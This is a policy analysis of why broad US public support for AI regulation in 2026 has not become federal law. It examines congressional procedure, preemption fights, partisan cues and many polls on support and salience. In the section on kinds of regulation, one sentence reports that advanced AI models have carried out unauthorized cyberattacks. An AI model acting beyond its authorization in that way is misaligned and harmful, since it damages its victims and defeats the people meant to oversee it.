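# Partisan polarization, public salience and the political will to regulate AI

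## What has to happen before public opinion becomes regulation?

Most Americans want rules for AI, but Congress has written few. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 91 percent of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems. Support that high leaves little room for the parties to disagree. If Republicans were three in ten of the people polled, and everyone who withheld support was a Republican, about 70 percent of Republicans would still have been in favor.

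Yet in early December 2026 the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, meaning one that places general duties on the companies that build these systems. Congress has legislated on narrower matters. For example, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. The broader bills have stalled. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September 17, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

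For public opinion to become law, people have to hold a view and rank it high enough to act on it. Politicians have to notice, and the issue has to get onto the agenda. A coalition large enough to pass a bill then has to agree on one text, and opponents of that text have to fail to stop it. The 91 percent figure is evidence about whether people hold a view, but very little evidence about the other conditions.

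The conditions don't have to arise in that order. Politicians often take a position first and then persuade their voters, and a shock can put an issue on the agenda before most people have thought about it. In September 2026, the AI industry's own warnings about its most advanced models led members of Congress to call for guardrails, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

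### From a view to a place on the agenda

Salience is the weight people give an issue relative to others, especially when they vote, whichever side they take. Someone who tells a pollster that AI companies should test their models before release, but votes for a senator based on grocery prices, supports AI regulation and gives it low salience. Respondents give up nothing by saying yes to a question about guardrails, so their answers cannot show what they would give up for guardrails.

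Salience determines whether voters act on a view by voting, donating or calling a congressional office, which are the things a politician can observe. Even these actions can be hard to interpret. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country," according to Newsweek. Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue on the campaign trail. They could both be right, since an issue can come up in races across the country without being the main issue in any of them, but a senator planning the next two years would draw different lessons from the two accounts.

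Congress has far more bills than floor time, and in each chamber the leaders of the majority party largely decide which ones get a vote. In mid-September John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, told Roll Call that he saw no AI proposal close to a vote, citing the short calendar and other priorities. Several senators said that the Republicans' policy lunch that week had not discussed AI regulation in depth. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance to act before the midterms "essentially shut."

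The missing element at this point is usually called political will, the readiness of officeholders to spend time, votes and money on passing a rule against opposition. Statements of concern are weak evidence of it because they take little effort. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, came closer to showing it when they pressed the leadership for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). So did the House Democrats who asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Staying in Washington would have taken days away from their campaigns, although a minority that expects the Speaker to refuse risks little by asking.

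### Getting a bill through

A federal bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical words before it goes to the president. The House decides by simple majority. Passing the Senate is harder because of the filibuster, a practice that means most bills need 60 of 100 votes to proceed. A special procedure lets budget bills pass with a simple majority, but it covers taxing and spending, so a rule requiring companies to test their models would fit badly. The president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators if all of them vote.

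Because of these thresholds, winning an election does not guarantee that a party can pass AI regulation. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a November 19 letter that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Even if all 56 Democrats voted together, they would need four Republicans to bring an AI bill to a vote and eleven to override a veto. President Donald Trump has called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and opposes new restrictions on American AI companies, so the threshold for overriding a veto may matter as much as the threshold for bringing a bill to a vote.

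Opponents of a bill have the easier task because they need to win only once. A committee chair can decline to take it up, the Speaker can keep it off the floor, 41 senators can block a vote on it, and the president can veto it. Money can influence any of these people. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. One funded by AI investors could advertise against a legislator who sponsored a safety bill, which could discourage other legislators from supporting similar bills.

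Before any of that, supporters have to agree on a text. On AI, the hardest disagreement has been over preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a House framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July, Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A Senate draft went further and would let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, and it too would override state laws (Stan, 2026,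 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

That bargain is appealing because it gives developers one national rulebook and the public a federal standard. But anyone who thinks the standard is too weak loses the state laws and gets little in return. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption on those terms, and Roll Call found that preemption had also made the Obernolte–Trahan measure unpopular with some AI safety advocates. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had already described a party divided between compromise and sweeping rules. These disagreements are among people who want regulation. They can prevent a coalition from forming, and a poll question about guardrails would not detect them.

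Presidents and states can act on AI without Congress. A president can issue an executive order directing federal agencies within the powers that the Constitution and existing laws already give them, but the next president can revoke it. States can pass their own laws wherever federal law does not override them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted transparency, safety framework and incident reporting requirements for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Six months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI, they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The trend continued through the year, according to an industry association report announced in Jones's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation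 This Year* (2026).

Few state legislatures have anything like the 60-vote rule, so AI bills usually face an easier procedure there. But Democrats also held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three of those states, so the comparison cannot show whether the same public got AI laws because the procedure was easier or because the party in power was more willing.

### Where party division enters

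Partisan polarization is a wide gap between the positions of the two parties. Elite polarization is the gap among politicians, mass polarization is the gap among voters, and either can exist without the other. The elite gap on AI showed in September 2026, when Johnson said that AI companies "can self-regulate" and Cantwell demanded strong federal standards with independent testing. But members of both parties also backed bills together. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would set up a federal program to test advanced AI, and a bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. The retiring Republican senator Thom Tillis rejected Trump's word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to act first. An example of mass polarization on AI would be if about 80 percent of Democrats but 40 percent of Republicans wanted tests before release.

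Partisan sorting, in which opinion on an issue comes to match party more closely, can happen without any change in total support. If two parties of equal size each start with 60 percent in favor of testing, and support then rises to 80 percent among Democrats and falls to 40 percent among Republicans, the national figure is still 60 percent. A poll that reported only the total would show no change, but a Republican member of Congress, who has to win a primary, would now find that most of the party's voters no longer favor testing.

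Voters may sort themselves in this way because they follow party cues, the signals of where a party or its leaders stand. Trump's "hoax" post was such a cue for Republicans. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, sent a more complicated one when he cited Trahan's work with a Republican as an example of what his party was doing on AI. Late in the process, polarization shrinks the pool of votes for a coalition and gives opponents more chances to block regulation. Through party cues, it can also change the opinions that the process started from.

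A related idea is issue ownership, the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Hickenlooper openly sought this in his letter, proposing a Select Committee on AI partly as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust." Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating at the time how to establish guardrails quickly. A party that owns an issue gains when voters care about it, so it has good reason to raise the issue's salience. But if AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, each of the four Republicans whom the Democrats need would be helping the other party to a victory. It is unclear how strong that effect is, and public pressure could grow fast enough to outweigh it.

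Loyalties other than party also matter, including culture-war identities, which are social identities, such as populist, religious or environmentalist, tied to a side in disputes over values and status. On AI, these identities do not yet line up neatly with party. The "Pro-Human AI Assembly," held in Washington in September, featured both Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, two populists who agree on little else.

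### The kinds of AI regulation

Pollsters and politicians often treat AI regulation as a single issue. One paragraph of Hickenlooper's letter covers young people's first jobs, energy bills, water for farms and the risk of a catastrophic incident. A person who wants guardrails might have any of these concerns in mind, and the rules that would address them have almost nothing in common.

Child protection rules cover what chatbots may say to minors and whether companies must check ages. The harm is easy to picture and neither party wants to defend it, so support is probably broad and the party gap small. Rules on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people, share that advantage when they address sexual abuse, but less so when they address politics, because banning faked campaign material raises free speech objections.

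To address AI's effect on jobs, lawmakers could tax automation, pay for retraining or require employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Many people in both parties may worry about their work yet disagree on these remedies, because the parties have long been divided over how far government should intervene in the labor market.

Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, are the industry's most visible local sign. They raise questions about electricity prices, water and land, and the people who live near them need no technical knowledge to form an opinion. Data center measures were the only kind of AI legislation that advanced in Congress that autumn. On September 16 the House passed a bill that would have state utility regulators consider a standard for charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need. A duty to consider a standard is weak. News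 From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described the only AI action that Congress could plausibly take before the election as a "relatively toothless" measure on consumer electricity costs.

AI safety regulation aims to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI through rules such as testing before release, incident reporting and limits on development. Proposals range from the FRONTIER Act's audits to Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence. The danger is no longer purely hypothetical, since advanced models have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports. Still, most voters have never felt it the way they feel a power bill, and the worst harms lie in the future. Support for safety regulation may be as wide as for the other kinds, but there is less reason to expect people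 to vote on it.

Evidence about one kind therefore does not by itself support conclusions about another. A member of Congress who voted for the data center bill in September could truthfully campaign on having done something about AI, even though the bill would have imposed no new safety duty on developers of frontier models.

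## How broad and how firm is public support for regulating AI?

In 2026, majorities of Americans in both parties told pollsters that the government had not done enough about AI, that it should test new models, and that the technology was moving too fast, although the Republican majorities were sometimes thin. Pollsters usually ask general questions like these and seldom ask about a particular bill.

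The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a representative panel the same question in the spring and summer. The share who thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI was 65 percent in the spring (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026) and 68 percent in the summer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Fox News (2026), whose polls are run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) breaks down those answers by party.

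*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a joint research center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. YouGov (2026) also asked how fast AI is developing in a poll for The Economist.

Two other sponsors campaign for AI regulation, which gives them a reason to choose questions and publish results that favor it. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a poll by one of them, the AI Policy Institute. The other, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), surveyed only Republican voters for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). An asterisk marks both sponsors in the table.

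| Poll | Dates (2026) and sample | Question | Cautious answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb. 17–March 20; 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done "too little," "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little | 77% | 53% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19; 1,320 adults | The same | 68% too little | 80% | 58% |
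| Fox News | May 15–18; 1,002 registered voters | Should AI regulation prioritize protecting public interests, "even if it slows innovation," or promoting innovation, "even if it increases risks to the public"? | 80% protecting the public | 83% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute*, in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram | June 10–11; 1,007 likely voters | Support for a government "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before wide release | 68% support | 76% | 64% |
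| ARI* | May 8–10; 750 Republican voters | Support for a plan Trump is considering, to let the government test advanced AI for national security risks before release | 77% support | not asked | 77% |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | Sept. 24–28; 2,140 adults | Is AI in the U.S. developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1; U.S. adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 65% too quickly | 71% | 66% |

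The party gap depends a good deal on the question. It exceeds 20 points in both Annenberg surveys but is only 6 in the Fox News poll. One likely reason is that Annenberg, unlike Fox News, asked people to rate the government's record, so a Republican who answered "too little" in 2026 was criticizing a Republican administration.

That explanation does not cover the questions about speed, on which YouGov found 66 percent of Republicans worried in early June and AP-NORC 54 percent in late September. Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer, but the two pollsters use different methods, and results can move several points without any obvious cause. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) put the overall figure in the Economist/YouGov series at 71 percent in mid-May. It was 6 points lower about three weeks later.

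The smallest Republican majority, the 53 percent in Annenberg's spring survey, comes from about 500 interviews. The margin of error is between 5 and 6 points, so the true share could have been slightly under half. Even so, most of the other Republicans (38 percent of all Republicans) were satisfied with the existing amount of regulation, and only 7 percent said the government had done too much.

Politico's *Poll* (2026) found Trump voters more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris's voters but still skeptical of letting the industry develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters were mostly not persuaded that having no regulation was best. It is less clear how much regulation people want. Political Bytes (2026) reported that two-thirds of Americans backed either strict regulations or "broad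 principles" for the industry, but an AI company could endorse broad principles while opposing every bill in Congress.

### What a yes to a pollster can mean

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, and it inflates support for regulation whenever "agree" favors regulation. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) found that 58 percent of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. Some of them might also have agreed, if asked, that the government should leave AI companies alone.

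Pollsters can reduce agreement bias by offering two opposed positions with a reason for each. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, did this in January 2026. In its poll, 57 percent thought states should be able to pass AI laws to address local needs, while 24 percent thought states should not, so that companies avoid a patchwork of rules, and 18 percent were unsure. The question began by mentioning that Trump had restricted such laws, which could have pushed his opponents toward the states' side. But it did not present a single statement to agree with, and neither did the Annenberg and Fox News questions. Agreement bias therefore cannot have produced these majorities, though it may add some points to support in the other polls.

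People who have never thought about AI policy will also often answer survey questions about it, out of politeness or based on whatever was last in the news. Researchers who ask about laws that do not exist reliably get some opinions on them. An explicit "not sure" option makes it easier for such people not to give an opinion. When Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people about the speed of AI, 15 percent chose that option and 57 percent said "too fast," several points below the AP-NORC and YouGov figures. The larger majorities in those polls therefore probably include some people with no settled view, but most people still say "too fast" when "not sure" is offered.

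Annenberg's data suggest that opinion is firmer on some questions than on others. In the spring, only 1 percent of respondents gave no opinion on whether the government had done enough, but 33 percent of the same sample were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. The way the survey presented "not sure" may explain part of this very large difference.

A more direct test is to ask the same people again. Annenberg reinterviewed 1,241 of its respondents after about four months and calculated the correlation between their two answers, which would be 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the answers were unrelated. It was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centers nearby. For how often people used AI, which they can report without having to make up an opinion, it was 0.66. Views of AI's effect were therefore about as stable as reports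 of everyday behavior, though the comparison is imperfect because people's use of AI does change over four months. Annenberg published no such correlation for the regulation question, but answers to it are unlikely to be random, since answers to a closely related question were not.

### The effect of wording

In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent said the country should establish AI guardrails, while 58 percent in another poll agreed with strict regulation. The two questions were about roughly the same thing, but "guardrails" suggests safety and "strict" suggests burdens. Wording may not explain the whole 33-point gap, because the polls are more than a year apart. Still, it makes little sense to quote either number as the level of public support. The public has no single level of support that a better question would reveal, because people are responding to different ideas of what the government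 would do.

Naming a politician may matter too. ARI attributed the testing plan to Trump in its question and gave national security as the purpose, and 77 percent of Republican voters supported it. A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked about formal review, in published wording that did not name Trump, and 64 percent of Republicans were in favor. Trump's endorsement may not explain the 13-point gap, because the samples differed, "test" may sound milder than "formal review," and the national security rationale alone could have produced the gap. To isolate the effect of the endorsement, a pollster would have to ask random halves of one sample the same question, with Trump's name for one half and without it for the other.

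Another problem is that some poll questions present no trade-off. Harbath, in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, found that 81 percent of voters considered it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question combines regulation with job protection, so a voter who cares only about jobs will say yes. It also asks only about having a plan, and it is hard to see why anyone would object to one.

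The AP-NORC poll let people rate each government priority separately, so they could have rated all of them as highly important. Instead, they favored control over speed. About 8 in 10 gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, and nearly as many to protecting workers, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

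### When regulation has a price

The Fox News question in the table does present a tradeoff, and 80 percent were willing to accept slower innovation in exchange for protection. But respondents who chose innovation had to openly accept "risks to the public," and few people want to tell an interviewer that they favor that. The 61-point margin therefore probably overstates how lopsided opinion is.

Opponents of regulation more often warn about China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), from the polling firm Change Research, found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules even if the United States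 might lose its lead in AI to China. Most voters in an earlier Change Research survey had supported keeping that lead and slowing China's progress.

Republicans seem less willing to trade competitiveness for regulation. In March 2025, majorities in every party preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive globally. In April 2026, when the question named China, Swartz wrote only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, which is not necessarily a majority. The wording and the date both changed, so either could explain the difference. Still, the warning about China appears to sway Republicans more than the general warning about innovation, where they were only 6 points less protective than Democrats.

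All of these drawbacks fall on the country or on companies, and none on the person answering. A harder question would involve something people expect to gain from AI, such as progress in medical research. In Annenberg's survey, 57 percent of respondents expected AI to help medical research, far more than expected it to help the economy. Support for testing before release might differ considerably if the question said testing could delay a new treatment by a year.

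Answers can also depend on the tradeoff a question poses, in ways that general worry about AI would not predict. In Fox News's December poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to favor slower development. But in May, they were less likely to put public protection ahead of innovation (66 percent did, compared with 88 percent of the older group). These two questions make it hard to say which group is more cautious.

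### After hearing both sides

Most people answer polls without having heard the case against regulation, so their support might collapse once a campaign against regulation begins. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested part of this concern in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave 1,202 adults a briefing, then arguments for and against each proposal, and only then asked for a decision. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the material. The survey covered rules for AI programs that make decisions in areas such as healthcare, hiring and banking.

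Between 59 and 69 percent of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77 and 84 percent found the arguments in favor convincing. After weighing the arguments, 79 percent wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use; the figure was 84 percent among Republicans and 81 percent among Democrats. Government audits of programs already in use had 78 percent support.

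These numbers imply that at least 36 percent of people were convinced by arguments on both sides, since at least 59 percent accepted an argument against regulation and at least 77 percent accepted one in favor. They may have seen merit in each side, as a deliberation exercise is supposed to encourage. The overlap could also reflect agreement bias again, since calling an argument convincing is a way of agreeing with it. The final choices are better evidence than the ratings, but agreement bias could affect them too, because people were still deciding whether to favor a proposal.

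The exercise rules out the simple worry that people support testing only because nobody has told them about the drawbacks. But it does not reproduce a political campaign, where the two sides rarely get equal time and the arguments come from politicians whom voters already like or dislike. Republicans who were willing to accept a government test in a neutral briefing might reject it if Trump attacked it. The proposals also concerned discrimination and security flaws in systems that affect people's lives today, so the result is weaker evidence of support for testing frontier models for catastrophic risk.

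### Choosing between kinds of regulation

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of options whose features vary at random and ask them to choose one from each pair. The researchers then compare many choices to see how much each feature raises or lowers an option's chance of being chosen. Having to choose makes it harder for people to favor everything, and they do not have to explain or even know which feature swayed them.

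In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

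Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. This somewhat understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of the pairs. Where the aims differed, the 12-point average implies that respondents chose safety roughly 60 percent of the time and innovation 40 percent. That preference is clear but much weaker than the 80 to 19 percent split in the Fox News poll, even though Americans had one of the strongest safety preferences of the seven countries. Americans also preferred government to company rule-making and had no clear preference between national and international rules.

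Irrelevant details also influenced respondents' choices in the experiment. They picked the first-listed proposal 55.8 percent of the time, regardless of its content. Their preference for government over company rule-making was about 4 points stronger in the second topic they saw than in the first, and about 3 points stronger in the third. That preference was only about 3 points overall, so its strength depended heavily on when the question came up. The preference for safety did not change significantly with topic order.

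Many respondents were also not paying close attention. A test question told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources, and 39 percent failed, including more than 4 in 10 of the Americans. Preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed, which suggests that careless answers made the preference for safety look weaker than it was, rather than creating it.

Left-right ideology played almost no role. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would favor government rule-making more than people on the right, but found no such difference. Ideology did not predict general support for AI regulation either. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to harm them personally more strongly preferred safety. In the United States, Eichen and colleagues similarly found that party identity had no significant effect on support for strict regulation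 after accounting for ideology and demographic traits.

By contrast, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, concluded from a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. They classified people by the party they intended to vote for, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg classified them by views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. A voter can be moderate on all of those and still follow a party's lead on AI, so a null result for ideology does not mean that partisanship won't affect support for AI regulation. Some American polls show 20-point gaps between the parties, which is a reason for caution.

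The design is also limited because every option was some form of regulation, so respondents could not choose to leave AI alone. Even the less popular proposals got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that few people wanted AI left alone. But respondents may have rated proposals generously, as they may on any survey question where supporting something doesn't require giving anything up.

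### Broad but shallow?

A skeptic could argue that these majorities reflect only a vague unease about AI, which pollsters turn into support for whatever rule they describe. That would explain why the numbers rise and fall with the wording, and why people are so unsure about who should regulate AI. In Fox News's December 2025 poll, 28 percent trusted the technology industry most with the job, 26 percent trusted state governments and 24 percent trusted Congress. Five months later, slightly more voters assigned "a great deal" of responsibility for regulating AI to the industry than to the federal government. A public with a worked-out position would probably not give so much responsibility to the companies it wants regulated.

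Polls on AI regulation are more consistent than they should be if respondents were inventing their opinions, as the skeptical reading holds. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that in 2024 the Pew Research Center found 58 percent of Americans thought the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent thought it had gone too far. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), compiled by Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, cites a September 2024 YouGov poll in which 72 percent wanted more regulation of the AI industry, including 66 percent of Trump supporters. It also cites an April 2025 Noble Predictive Insights poll in which 64 percent of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI. An advocacy group can leave out polls it dislikes, but Annenberg, Fox News and Pew have no such reason to favor one answer, and their results also show support for regulation.

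Support has also held up while other views of AI changed quickly. In July 2025, voters who called AI programs good for America outnumbered those who called them bad by 20 points, but by March 2026 the two groups were equal (Napolitan News Service, 2026). The Maryland researchers found 79 percent support for government testing within about two weeks of that July high point, so the demand for rules did not depend on AI being unpopular. Even among the small group in Annenberg's spring survey who expected AI to be "very positive" for the country, 43 percent said the government had done too little. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share saying "too little" rose by less than 3, a change small enough to be sampling error.

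Most Americans do seem to want more caution than they are getting, whether the pollster mentions a cost, presents both sides or asks again months later. The reply therefore explains the direction of opinion better than the skeptic does. But the skeptic explains why people have much weaker views on which rule to adopt or whom to put in charge of it. None of these polls measures how highly people rank AI against other concerns.

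In a January 2026 poll, 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same share as in 2023, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Many of those voters presumably want AI regulated. An opponent of a bill could agree with them that AI is dangerous but argue that the proposed agency would be slow, incompetent or easy for the largest companies to capture.

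## How much do voters care about AI compared with other issues?

In 2026, most American voters called AI regulation urgent, but hardly any named AI as the country's biggest problem. In May, 40 percent of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent called it very urgent. In July, fewer than 1 in 200 adults named technology of any kind as the most important problem. These results can both be accurate because people can consider an issue urgent without ranking it above all others.

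### Four ways to measure salience

The oldest method is to ask people to name problems without giving them a list. Gallup (2026), a polling company, asks a random sample of adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them name more than one. In July, 28 percent named the government or poor leadership, 12 percent named immigration, 11 percent named the economy in general, and 11 percent named the cost of living. Gallup's table has no line for AI. Fewer than 0.5 percent, or at most about 5 of the 1,200 people in the sample, named the closest category, "advancement of computers/technology."

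Pollsters can instead ask people to choose from a list, which saves them from having to think of an issue but makes the results depend heavily on what is listed. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, used both formats in a July survey for the Pew Research Center that asked which one issue people most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Healthcare was named by 4 percent of the half who answered in their own words and 19 percent of the half who chose from a list of five issues and "other." AI came up in 2 percent of the open answers but wasn't on the list, so it's unknown how much listing it would have raised that share.

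A third method is to ask people to rate issues one at a time. Gallup (2024) read voters a list and asked how important the candidates' positions on each issue would be to their vote, from "extremely important" to "not important." This method lets respondents call every issue important. When Gallup (2018) tested 12 issues before that year's midterms, majorities of registered voters rated 11 of them extremely or very important. This makes it hard to interpret the May finding that 77 percent called AI regulation urgent, since Fox News asked about the urgency of that issue alone.

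Forced choices come closest to what a voter does. A conjoint experiment could ask people to choose between imaginary candidates who differ in their party and their positions on AI, abortion and taxes. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment compared AI proposals only with one another, so it could not show whether AI would matter more to voters than healthcare or party loyalty.

Party loyalty by itself leaves AI little room to change votes in a general election. In the July survey, only 3 percent of Republicans and 2 percent of Democrats planned to vote for the other party's House candidate. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early October, 44 percent of registered voters thought of their vote as a vote against Trump. AI could still affect who turns out, how undecided people vote and who wins a primary.

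Voters who care a great deal about AI must also see a difference between the parties before the issue can help them choose a candidate. Daniller and colleagues found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with 33 percent on the budget deficit and 21 percent on immigration.

### Why one public gives such different answers

Suppose that 100 voters all consider AI regulation very urgent and the cost of living extremely urgent. If they were asked to rate each issue, all 100 would rate AI regulation as urgent. If they were instead asked an open question about the single top problem, none would name AI. Voters can sincerely give both answers because they can rate any number of issues as urgent but name only one as the top problem.

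Real surveys show the same pattern for issues much older than AI. The last column of the table comes from a March poll in which Fox News asked registered voters how concerned they were about a range of issues. The other columns cover all adults.

| Issue | Named as the most important problem, July (Gallup) | Named as the topic for candidates, July (Daniller and colleagues) | Chosen from a list as the topic, July (Daniller and colleagues) | Extremely or very concerned, March (Fox News) |
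|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 28% | 27% | 47% | 86% (inflation) |
| Healthcare | 4% | 4% | 19% | 81% |
| Unemployment and jobs | 1% | 1% | not on the list | 73% |
| AI | under 0.5% (technology) | 2% | not on the list | 66% |

Unemployment gets almost the same pattern of responses as AI, and few politicians would conclude that voters don't care about jobs. A tiny share on the open-ended question is therefore normal for any issue below the very top, and doesn't show that the concern people express about AI is fake.

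In the March poll, fewer voters worried about AI than about nine other issues, including gas prices, political divisions, terrorism and gun violence. AI tied with Iran getting a nuclear bomb and came just ahead of antisemitism (63 percent) and detentions by immigration agents (62 percent). Each of these issues worried between 62 and 86 percent of voters, so an issue could worry two-thirds of them and still rank near the bottom of the list.

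Many more people say they are concerned about AI when asked to rate it than mention it in answer to an open question. Differences in timing or sampling can't explain much of this gap, because it appears within a single July survey by Daniller and colleagues. In that survey, 49 percent of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, but only 2 percent of the half who got the open question wanted candidates to talk about technology or AI. Another 27 percent of that half gave no answer, but leaving them out raises the share only to about 3 percent.

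Polls probably undercount concern about AI because of how pollsters sort open answers. A person who fears losing a job to AI may say "jobs," and a person who blames a data center for a higher power bill may say "cost of living." Gallup would count both as economic problems. But even if everyone who named unemployment in July had been thinking of AI, the combined share for AI and unemployment would have been below 2 percent. The 11 percent who named the cost of living could include more people concerned about AI, though most of them probably weren't thinking of it.

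The open question is a better guide to what people already have in mind when they vote, while a rating gives a rough idea of how many might listen if a candidate or an event brought AI up. In the May poll, 84 percent of voters aged 65 and over called AI regulation urgent, compared with 69 percent of those under 30. Older people vote at higher rates in midterms, so concern was probably a little higher among people who voted than among all registered voters.

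Congressional staff seem to see voters' priorities in a way that is closer to the answers voters give to an open-ended question. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6 percent included AI or data centers, while 93 percent included inflation and the cost of living. Republican and Democratic staffers gave nearly the same answers on both.

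### The final weeks before the midterms

In the last polls before the election, voters put familiar issues first. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Clear majorities of both parties' voters said the same of the future of democracy. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. In an AP-NORC survey that did include AI, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of it, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026). A later section covers exit polls and data center votes, which give more direct evidence of what people acted on.

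If Democrats rate AI as more important than Republicans do, part of the difference may come from general alarm among voters whose party is out of power. Saad found that Democrats placed greater importance than Republicans on most issues. Kiley and colleagues found that Democratic voters were also more engaged, with a 17-point lead in the share who were "extremely motivated" to vote.

### Which worries about AI weigh most

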